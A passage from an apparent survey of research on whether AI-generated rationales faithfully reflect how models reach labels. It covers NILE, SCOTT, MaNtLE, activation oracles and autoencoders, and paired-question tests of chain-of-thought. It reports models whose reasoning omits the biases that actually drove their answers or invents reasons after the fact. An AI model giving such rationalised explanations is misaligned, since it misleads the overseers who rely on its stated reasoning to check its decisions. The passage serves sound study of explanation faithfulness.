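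The premise also fails if the writer has learned from the classifier's behaviour. Suppose a writer is trained on thousands of B's marks and rewarded when its rationales help a reader predict how B will mark edited versions of an answer. It would get more reward for rationales about length than for rationales about chlorophyll, so it would learn to write about length. The same training on A's marks would lead to different rationales.

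Training on the classifier's labels isn't enough to make the rationales faithful. If the example rationales come from people who assume that marks depend on key elements, the writer will learn to discuss key elements, even if every mark in its training data came from B.

### A separate explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, requires the classifier to use the explanations. The task is natural language inference, which has three labels. For each label, they trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on human explanations for that label. Given a new pair of sentences, one copy writes an explanation of why the second sentence follows from the first, another of why it contradicts the first, and the third of why it does neither. Another network scores each explanation alongside the two sentences. NILE predicts the label with the highest score and gives that label's explanation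 as the rationale.

For comparison, they built a version in which an ordinary classifier picks the label from the two sentences alone and the system then displays the explanation for that label, so the explanations can't affect the decision. Both systems use the same three generators, so whenever they agree on a label, they show the same explanation. Accuracy was 91.5% for the ordinary classifier and 90.7% for one version of NILE. On average, human judges accepted 81.4 out of 100 explanations from the ordinary classifier's system and 82.4 from NILE.

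NILE's advantage is that researchers can change the explanations and see whether the label changes. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair of sentences. This lowered the accuracy of an early version of the system only from 91.6% to 88.1%. That version had presumably learned to identify from an explanation's form which label it supported, and then to predict from the two sentences whether that label was right.

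To make its predictions depend on the explanations, the network was also trained to score the real explanation above random ones for the same label. Its accuracy with swapped explanations then fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, which is about chance. A sufficiency test, which measures accuracy from the explanations alone, would have wrongly favoured the original network, which scored 69.4%, over the retrained one, which scored 46.1%.

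The improved system clearly depends on its explanations, but perhaps not on the reasons in them. An explanation borrowed from another example usually mentions different people and objects, so a network that only checked for the right objects, such as a guitar or a dog, would fail the swapping test just as badly. Kumar and Talukdar accept that other shortcuts may remain. A harder test would keep the people and objects the same and change only the reason.

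### Penalising rationales that ignore the label

A writer can also ignore the label it receives, and produce the same text for "neutral" as for "contradiction". Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, discourage this with masked-label regularisation. They train one model to predict labels and another to write rationales from the text and label. The loss for the writer is

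L = −log P(r | x, y) − λ H(r | x, masked label)

The first term trains the model to produce the example rationale when it is given the label. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's word choices when a mask hides the label. The loss falls as H rises, so training makes those choices more uncertain when the label is hidden. The weight λ is only 0.0001. A single joint model then learns from the outputs of both.

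Veerubhotla and colleagues measured the effect by giving each text every possible label in turn and counting how often all the rationales were different. The figures are averages over three datasets.

| Model | Without the entropy term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate writer | 87.7% | 93.7% |
| Joint model trained on its rationales | 78.4% | 88.7% |

The rationales hardly became more useful for predicting the joint model's labels. Average simulatability rose from 7.62 to 7.88, but simulatability on language inference fell from 6.01 to 4.54.

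A model could get a perfect score for distinct rationales by starting each one with its label, as in "The label is neutral because". The score also rewards a model for justifying labels that no classifier has given. Veerubhotla and colleagues note that their model's reasoning for an incorrect label is wrong, and consider this desirable because a rationale should reflect the label it explains. That is sensible if the classifier did output the incorrect label, but the model would have produced a rationale for any other label just as easily.

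They describe this kind of dependence as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but even that seems too strong. The rationale "The mark depends only on the number of words, which is 32" is faithful to classifier B and would be the same whatever mark B gave. More importantly, the entropy term makes r depend more on y, but to distinguish A from B, r would have to depend on θ when x and y are fixed. The writer learns from labels that the predictor assigned, so it isn't strictly independent of the predictor, but the loss doesn't reward it for learning how the predictor works.

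### SCOTT: tying the answer to the rationale

*SCOTT* (2023), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, begins by observing that language models often explain a known answer badly. Of 100 sampled GPT-3 rationales, 42% added no new information and 37% failed to justify the answer. For example, GPT-3's explanation for why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone was that a Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes.

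Their remedy has two parts. The first, contrastive decoding, applies to a large "teacher" model that receives a question q and its correct answer a* and writes a rationale. For each candidate word t, the program compares the word's probability given the correct answer with its probability given a wrong answer a′:

G(t) = log [P(t | q, a*, earlier words) / P(t | q, a′, earlier words)]

It then chooses the word with the highest P + G, where P is the word's probability given the correct answer. Suppose the next word in the pancake rationale is "cat" with probability 0.30 whichever answer the teacher receives, while "meat" has probability 0.20 given "no" and 0.05 given "yes". Ordinary decoding picks "cat", but contrastive decoding picks "meat" because its total is 0.20 + log 4 ≈ 1.59, compared with 0.30 for "cat".

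On a set of yes-or-no questions, human judges found that this raised the share of rationales supporting the answer from 48% to 63%. The reasoning can still be unsound. One rationale that Wang and colleagues list as an improvement argues that a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure because they contain about 0.5 g of sodium and the recommended intake is 2,400 mg. But 0.5 g is only 500 mg, well within that limit.

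The second part, counterfactual training, applies to a smaller "student" model that writes a rationale and then an answer. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student has to give the wrong answer when it receives one of them. This makes it harder for the student to guess the answer from the question without using the rationale.

The table shows results on the yes-or-no questions and a fact-checking task. The gain is the simulatability of the student's rationales, in percentage points.

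| Student's training rationales | Yes/no: gain | Yes/no: accuracy | Fact-checking: gain | Fact-checking: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.4 | 63.6 | 14.0 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary decoding | 19.4 | 61.5 | 16.2 | 79.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 20.8 | 60.6 | 17.5 | 80.2 |
| Contrastive decoding and counterfactual training | 29.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 78.5 |

Counterfactual training produced most of the improvement on both tasks, though accuracy was slightly lower than with human rationales. Wang and colleagues also replaced half the words in the students' rationales with random ones. On commonsense questions, this lowered the accuracy of the student trained on human rationales by only 1.1 percentage points, so its answers had depended little on its rationales. Accuracy fell more for students trained with SCOTT's two techniques. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful,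 apparently because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

One weakness is that a keyword tells the student whether each training example is factual or counterfactual. The student could in principle follow the rationale only when it sees the counterfactual keyword and use the old shortcut otherwise, though the results suggest that the training has some effect on ordinary questions too.

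Contrastive decoding has the same limit as masked-label regularisation, since it ties the rationale to the label but not to whatever produced the label. Counterfactual training does more, because it makes the student model's answer depend on its own rationale. But like NILE, it does this by changing the model that answers, so it can't show a school how its existing classifier marked an answer.

### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

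STaR and SCOTT both train a model on reasoning that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, wrote with the answer in view. The trained model then has to reason without it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this mismatch. (AERA mostly avoids the problem, because LongT5 outputs a mark before its rationale and so always has a mark to explain.)

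They measure how strongly a piece of reasoning R depends on the answer A to a question Q in three ways:

- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much more predictable the reasoning becomes when the model can see the answer. At several points in the text, they calculate H(next word | Q, R so far) − H(next word | Q, A, R so far), and average the results.
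- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much the finished reasoning helps to predict the answer. If the answer has an average surprisal of 2 bits per token given the question, and 1.5 bits given the question and the reasoning, the score is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

One fix is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues call this suppression and compare it with their own method, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, in which the model first writes an outline and then writes the full reasoning from it. Each step in the outline has a label, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out specific results ("calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5"). In another version, they train a model to produce such outlines reliably and use its reasoning as training data.

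The table gives the anchoring scores on a common scale from 0 to 100, where lower means less dependence on the answer. The last two columns show Qwen3-8B's scores after training on each kind of reasoning. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | – | 70.0 |
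| Plain request for reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, trained version | – | – | – | 59.5 | 44.2 |

Suppression slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away, much as people who try not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. The evidence for this appealing explanation is thin. When they repeated the measurements with a larger model, suppression raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure to support the same claim, but the effect largely disappeared after recalibration. They now report this and have dropped the measure,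 partly because it was sensitive to the length of the reasoning.

The skeleton's advantage is larger and appears on all three measures for both models. It still offers no guarantee, because the model is given the answer before it writes the skeleton and the reasoning. Peng and colleagues give a theoretical limit on how much the skeleton can reveal, but not on how much the reasoning can.

The training results are harder to interpret. The anchoring scores in the table come from a small model's reasoning, while the students learned from a much larger model's, so the table doesn't directly link low anchoring to better students. AIME scores fell from 70.0 to 33.3, but Peng and colleagues note that the training data contained little comparable mathematics. They didn't run AIME on a student trained on ordinary forward reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from showing the answer.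 Showing the answer seems to have done little harm in a smaller experiment on ArenaHard, where ordinary forward reasoning scored 45.2, plain backward reasoning 44.0 and the trained skeleton version 55.1.

Their aim is in some ways the opposite of Veerubhotla and colleagues', whose masked-label regularisation makes a rationale depend more on the label. The skeleton makes reasoning depend less on the answer. Both aims can be right, because a rationale for a known label should fit that label, whereas a student needs examples of reasoning it could have produced without being given the answer.

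## Explainers that see more of the classifier than its label

To tell classifier A, which counts key elements, from classifier B, which counts words, a writer needs evidence that differs between the two. Researchers have tried scores for each word or sentence, the classifier's outputs on altered texts, its labels for many inputs, and the numbers inside its network. Each makes a faithful rationale possible, but the writer can still misread the evidence.

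### Turning scores into sentences

Suppose somebody deletes each sentence of the plant answer in turn and records how far the probability of 2 points falls. These figures are invented:

| Deleted sentence | Fall for A | Fall for B |
|---|---|---|
| Roots and water (17 words) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chlorophyll and sunlight (8 words) | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Air (7 words) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

These scores distinguish the two classifiers. Deleting a sentence that contains a key element lowers A's probability by the same amount whether the sentence is long or short, while B's probability falls most when the longest sentence is deleted. But the usual way to put such scores into words is to name the top-scoring part, which for B gives "The classifier relies mainly on the sentence about roots and water." A teacher would conclude from this that B rewards the mention of water, even though deleting that sentence has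 the largest effect only because it is the longest.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several ways of wording such scores. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method found the sentences or words that most influenced each answer. One version put these into a fixed template beginning "The model mainly relies on". In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the passage, with and without the explanation. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions when the explanation was included.

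| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The clumsy template did far better than the fluent sentence, and Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its style. But much of that information may be about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning improved prediction of Llama itself by 24.0 points, and of the other two models by 18.2 points on average. The gains from templates also did not carry over reliably to another test, in which a smaller model learned from the explanations.

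### Answers to altered texts

Deleting a sentence changes both the content and the length of an answer, while replacing it with one of the same length changes only the content. If 17 words about football replace the sentence about water, A's mark falls to 1 and B's stays at 2. This rules out water as B's reason, but it doesn't show that B counts words. B might count characters or sentences, or give every answer 2 points, and the writer would need further alterations to tell which.

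*Walk the Talk?* (2025) checks finished explanations by altering inputs and comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answer with the concepts its explanation mentions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead trained a model to predict how an alteration would affect the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. A copy of Qwen3-8B learned to state the outcome in words.

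On new questions, the trained copy got the whole statement right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama model and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in roughly half. The copy's lead over Llama suggests that having the same internals as the model being explained helps.

A prediction is unnecessary for a single hint, however, because running the original model again without the hint always gives the right result. A trained explainer is more useful when there are too many possible alterations to try, or when each one takes a lot of compute. Even then, Li, Guo and colleagues recommend validating its output with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

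### MaNtLE: a rule from many predictions

A batch of marks can also distinguish A from B, since a short answer that names all three elements might get 3 points from A and 1 from B. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model, *MaNtLE*, to read a batch of a classifier's predictions and state the rule behind them. It works only on tables with named columns, not on raw text.

1. A program writes out 10 to 12 rows as text, giving the value in each column and the classifier's label. It treats the label of interest as one class and all others as "not" that label.
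2. T5-Large, the language model, writes a rule of the form "If …, then …".
3. In the best version, called PerFeat, the model writes a rule starting with each column in turn. The program applies every rule to the rows and keeps the one that matches most of the classifier's labels.

Training this model required thousands of classifiers with known explanations, which nobody had. Menon and colleagues therefore created about 200,000 synthetic tasks. For each one, a program generated a rule and matching rows of data, and the model had to recover the rule from the data. The rules came in 24 types, depending on whether they contained negations, "and" or "or", and words such as "seldom".

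The model's explanations often came close to the true rule on new synthetic tasks. In one task, the answer was "no" for values of "pdsu" (a nonsense column name) up to 1014, and the model wrote "If pdsu not greater than 1020, then it is certainly no". On a task whose rule had two conditions, it gave only one and added "definitely".

The main comparison used simulated users, which are programs that apply an explanation literally, on three real datasets (income, reoffending and travel insurance) with four classifiers for each. The baselines were LIME and Anchors, which searches for if-then rules. No method could query the classifier more than 15 times. The table shows the percentage of rows for which the explanation led the simulated user to the classifier's label, averaged from the published results for all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier.

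| Method | Rows it was explaining | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Anchors | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| MaNtLE, most likely rule | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| MaNtLE, PerFeat | 72.2 | 55.4 |

Menon and colleagues call the first column faithfulness, and report that PerFeat is 37% more faithful than LIME and 11% more faithful than Anchors. But PerFeat uses this same score to choose its rule. Compared with taking the most likely rule, this gained 17 points on the rows being explained but only 2 on new rows. Anchors did better than PerFeat on new rows in 8 of the 12 combinations. The limit of 15 queries also put LIME at a disadvantage, since it normally makes about 5,000.

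The results with people are more impressive because LIME and Anchors had their full budgets there. Twenty-three people predicted an income classifier's labels before and after reading explanations. With MaNtLE, their predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19%, compared with 15% and 38% for LIME and 19% and 31% for Anchors.

Using MaNtLE on exam answers would require turning each answer into columns, such as "mentions water" and "number of words". If one column gave the length, MaNtLE could output "If number of words greater than 30, then 2 points" for B. Otherwise, the best available rule might be about key elements, because longer answers tend to mention more of them. Even with the length column, a dozen answers may fit both rules equally well.

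### Decision trees, where the true path is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most real classifiers, so checks like these can test only what an explanation predicts. A decision tree is an exception. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each depending on the previous results, and the path it takes to a label is the exact reason for that label. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five language models to imitate such trees, using 2,000 training inputs and 200 test inputs.

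One decision tree classified pairs of numbers using up to seven questions. Another applied made-up approval rules to real mortgage applications. The model gave the label on the command "ANSWER" and wrote out the comparisons and the resulting label on the command "EXPLAIN". It produced each output without access to the other. In a second version, the model first wrote a short string recording the result of each comparison and the final label, then received this string as part of the input for both outputs. For A, the string might be "water yes, carbon dioxide no, light yes, 2", and for B "over 28 words yes, over 40 words no, 2".

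The ranges below cover the five models, in percent.

| Tree | Shared string | Answer correct | Explanation's label correct | Both labels the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | No | 45.0–52.0 | 97.5–99.5 | 43.5–50.5 |
| Numbers | Yes | 71.5–87.5 | 71.5–87.5 | 99.5–100 |
| Mortgages | No | 81.0–86.5 | 93.5–99.0 | 82.0–87.5 |
| Mortgages | Yes | 97.0–100 | 97.0–100 | 100 |

Without the string, the explanations for the number tree described the tree almost perfectly, but they matched the model's own answer only about half the time. The model could follow the tree when it wrote out every step, but it was more or less guessing when it had to answer at once. A reader who checked these explanations against the tree would have rated them highly, even though they were unfaithful to the model.

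With the string, the explanations became less accurate about the tree but nearly always agreed with the answer. Llama 3's comparisons were 99.5% accurate at the first step and 74.5% accurate at the seventh, and its explanations repeated every mistake in the string. When Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped entries in the string, almost all the changes carried over into the explanations and answers.

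This is good evidence that both outputs depend on the string. It is weaker evidence that the answer depends on each comparison, because the string ends with the label and the model could copy that. With 200 test inputs, a perfect match is compatible with a true mismatch rate of about 1.5%.

The result is hard to extend to ordinary text classifiers. An encoder combines many features at once, so it has no list of yes-or-no decisions to put in the training data. If people wrote the strings themselves, they would probably write about key elements, even for B. The method also trains a new model to imitate the classifier's answers, and the explanations describe that imitator. If the imitator of B learned a slightly different rule, a faithful explanation of the imitator would be wrong about B.

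### Comparison with a transparent classifier

A simple classifier trained for the same task can also provide checkable evidence. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label more than 100,000 texts and explain each label. Patil used linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, to find the five words in each text that most supported a label and the five that most counted against it. The table gives the average percentage of these words that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanations, for logistic regression.

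| Dataset | Supporting words, correct label | Supporting words, wrong label | Opposing words, correct label | Opposing words, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia entities | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

Explanations of correct labels mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones on all three datasets. The pattern also held for a second type of linear classifier and for lists of three or seven words.

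How Patil sorted the words may explain part of this. The detailed description defines support relative to the label that the linear classifier predicts, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose an article reports a chipmaker's profits. The linear classifier correctly outputs "business", but DeepSeek-R1 outputs "science and technology" and cites the word "chip". That word is opposing evidence because it counts against "business", even though it supports the label DeepSeek-R1 gave. DeepSeek-R1's wrong labels would then come with more "opposing" words almost automatically.

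Patil also tested whether the words affect DeepSeek-R1's predictions by removing them from the AG News articles. Accuracy was 84.7% on the full articles, 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without randomly chosen words and 87.7% without the opposing words. Removing the supporting words therefore made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

Patil says that the comparison measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness. A linear classifier trained on examiners' marks would produce the same word lists for A and B. Training one on each classifier's own marks would be more informative, although a list of words is a poor way to show that B uses only the word count.

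### Explanations from internal activations

If the classifier is a language model, an explainer can also receive its activations, the internal numbers that NeuroFaith alters. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to take these numbers as input and answer questions about them, such as whether they come from a positive review. The roughly one million training examples included classification questions and exercises in predicting the surrounding words.

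An explainer could do well at this by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls a text-inversion confound. It would then have no more information than a writer that has only the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that an earlier explainer of this kind answered 64% of factual questions correctly from Llama 3's activations, and that Llama 3 did equally well from the text alone.

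They also trained an explainer on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. An accurate explainer would have reported none of them, but 12% to 45% of this explainer's answers matched them, depending on the type of fact. Similarly, an explainer that has learned how teachers usually mark photosynthesis questions might attribute that method to B.

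Karvonen and colleagues ran the opposite test by teaching the target model made-up biographies and giving the oracle only the activations for a person's name. The oracles for open models identified details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

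Natural language autoencoders need no example explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version in which one model turns an activation h into a description z, and another turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so it rewards descriptions that preserve information about h but doesn't directly reward true ones.

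Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which it would normally complete with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The new line's ending fitted the edit about half the time.

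Even a correct description may list things that don't affect the label. If B were a language model, its activations might well record that the answer mentions water, because language models represent much about any text they read. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar case. They gave 30 questions with the correct option marked to Qwen3-8B, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the description whether the mark had caused the error. They knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the mark.

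Scores on this test rose early in training, then stopped improving, and better autoencoders didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a finding that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than methods that used only the transcript.

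Changing the activations gives more direct evidence. Li, Guo and colleagues replaced some of Qwen's activations for a sentence about Paris with those for a sentence about Rome, and trained a copy of Qwen to predict the effect on the output. The copy's predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. Such results could even distinguish A from the lookup table T, which has no water detector.

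### Errors that fluent prose hides

Fluent prose can make errors in the evidence harder to notice. A table of scores shows when two sentences are nearly tied, but a phrase like "relies mainly on" doesn't. MaNtLE used "certainly" with a threshold that was slightly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that asking an oracle to state its confidence in words doesn't solve the problem. Omissions are even harder to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but missing from the oracle's answers.

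Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as autoencoders train, their descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. This is awkward because readers who find the descriptions useful have less reason to check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the false details usually fit the theme of the text, such as a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Such errors are more informative than random ones, but also more convincing.

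In the MaNtLE study, LIME's raw scores made people's predictions worse more often than better, so the objection isn't a reason to show people only raw scores. Better training can also reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions considerably more accurate by using a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. They used the judge only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, so the improvement is in grounding.

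Claims about the classifier need to be tested on the classifier, and some wordings make them easier to test. For example, a teacher can check the claim "Replacing the sentence about water with 17 words about football leaves the mark at 2" by making the change and running the classifier again. The claim "The classifier recognised the role of water" sounds more like an explanation, but it doesn't give the teacher a definite test to run.

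## Models that produce the label and the rationale together

When one language model outputs both the label and the rationale, the rationale can influence the label only if the model writes it first.

### What the order of output settles

If the label comes first (X→YR), the probability of a label y and a rationale r for a text x splits as

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

If the rationale comes first (X→R→Y), it splits as

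P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Both lines are the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two variables in either order, so the algebra alone doesn't show what caused what. That depends on the sampling order, because the program draws from the first factor and fixes the result before drawing from the second. If the label is drawn first, the rationale r can't affect it, because the first factor doesn't contain r. The rationale can affect the label only when it is drawn first, since r then appears in the label's factor.

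Even when a model writes its rationale before the label, the rationale may have no effect on the label. Suppose a language model marks an answer about plants and writes its rationale first. In 90% of runs the rationale is "It covers water and light", and the model then gives 2 points with probability 0.98. In the other 10%, the model writes that "needs air" counts as a mention of carbon dioxide, and then gives 2 points with probability only 0.05. Its overall probability of giving 2 points is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887. A second model writes the same rationales equally often, but gives 2 points with probability 0.887 after either of them. Both models give 2 points equally often, but only the first model's mark depends on the rationale.

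Even in the first model, the rationale may not be where the mark came from. The network may already favour an answer y₀ before it writes a word, and produce a rationale to suit:

P(r | x) = Σ_y₀ P(y₀ | x) · P(r | x, y₀)

Editing the rationale could then change the label, but in normal use the rationale would only convey a label the model had already selected. This is effectively the label-first order, except that the output doesn't show the first label.

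Siegel and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work. A rationale is causally faithful if the label depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the label. Only a rationale written before the label can be causally faithful, but a rationale written before or after the label can be explanatorily faithful. If classifier B could write, and added "The answer has 32 words" after its mark, that sentence would correctly explain the mark without having influenced it. Similarly, a rationale can be accurate even if the network had internally settled on an answer before writing it. The network may have favoured 2 points because it detected water and light, in which case a rationale about water and light is accurate.

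### Pipelines and joint models

In a pipeline, the two-model form of explain-then-predict, the second model predicts the label from the rationale alone, but even human rationales often leave out information it needs. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found a problem with the first model, which generates the rationale before a label has been chosen. To produce a useful rationale, it must first predict the label itself, although it is never shown labels in training.

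They compared such a rationale generator with a joint model that outputs the label and then the rationale. Both were versions of T5-Base (220 million parameters). A separate predictor, trained on human rationales, then predicted the label from each model's rationales. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Task | Human rationales | Writer without labels | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 97.67 | 89.11 | 90.52 |
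| Commonsense questions, three options | 84.84 | 53.47 | 62.00 |
| Commonsense questions, five options | 68.63 | 45.45 | 53.15 |

The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct label more often than the pipeline's, especially on the commonsense questions. This is a good reason to doubt pipelines for such tasks, but it doesn't show that the joint model's rationales are faithful. The joint model outputs its label first, so its rationale can simply repeat the label. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, it answered "have fun" and gave the rationale that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do.

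### Two tests of association

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore asked whether the joint model's labels and rationales are at least connected inside the network. Their first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the label and the rationale are connected, they should degrade at about the same level of noise.

Label accuracy and rationale quality deteriorated at similar noise levels. On the three-option questions, accuracy fell most sharply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality, measured as simulatability against the correct label, was lowest at 20. On a question about a hamburger, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a usable reason at a variance of 15, but at 20 it wrote that a hamburger is a hamburger. The other two datasets led to the same conclusion.

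The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. Let x_i be the numbers representing input word i, and let ℓ_k be the score that the model gives to the k-th word it outputs. The importance of word i for the label is

a_L(i) = Σ_{k in label} ‖∂ℓ_k / ∂x_i‖₁

that is, how strongly small changes to word i affect the scores of the label's words. Summing over the rationale's words instead gives a_R(i). Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words by one measure, retrained the model on what was left, and checked the other output. Removing the words that mattered for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than removing random words did, and removing the words that mattered for the label damaged the rationales more. This held on all three datasets.

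They describe both properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If noise changed the labels completely and left the rationales unchanged, the rationales could hardly be describing how the labels came about. But the two outputs can be associated even when the rationale is unfaithful. A joint model could mark by length, like B, but write about key elements. Deleting the sentence about roots and water would shorten the answer and remove a key element, so both outputs would get worse. Heavy noise would ruin both too. At the noise level where the model writes "a hamburger is a hamburger", two unrelated networks reading the same input would probably have failed as well.

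Models can also be trained more directly for faithfulness. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to find the most influential word in each text, then trained models to give that word as their explanation. Faithfulness generally improved across several classification tasks, and training on one style of explanation also helped with others. However, the explanations can only be as good as the attribution method, and the experiments mostly covered single words rather than full sentences.

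### The same answer to opposite questions

Most evidence about generating the rationale before the label comes from chain-of-thought research. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces two kinds of experiment to 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

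Both methods involve tampering, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary yes-or-no questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. The questions came in pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. The researchers built 4,834 pairs on subjects such as places, books and films, filtered out ambiguous ones, and collected ten responses per question from each of 15 leading models.

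A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of that type, the model favours yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it does worse on is the one whose correct answer goes against that bias.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Its accuracy was therefore 99% on the first question and at most 37% on the second. The order of the places evidently affected the answer, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

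Some of the rates, as a share of all pairs, were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length before answering did well, but more reasoning wasn't always better. With a larger reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unfaithful rationales slightly more often, because it answered some questions it had previously declined for lack of information and invented reasons for those answers.

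These rates don't estimate how many chains of thought are unfaithful. The test catches a bias only if reversing the question exposes it, so it could miss a model that marked exams by length. It may also flag some pairs in which the reasoning is faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film, and each chain might then accurately describe how the model reached its answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

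### Answers that exist before the reasoning

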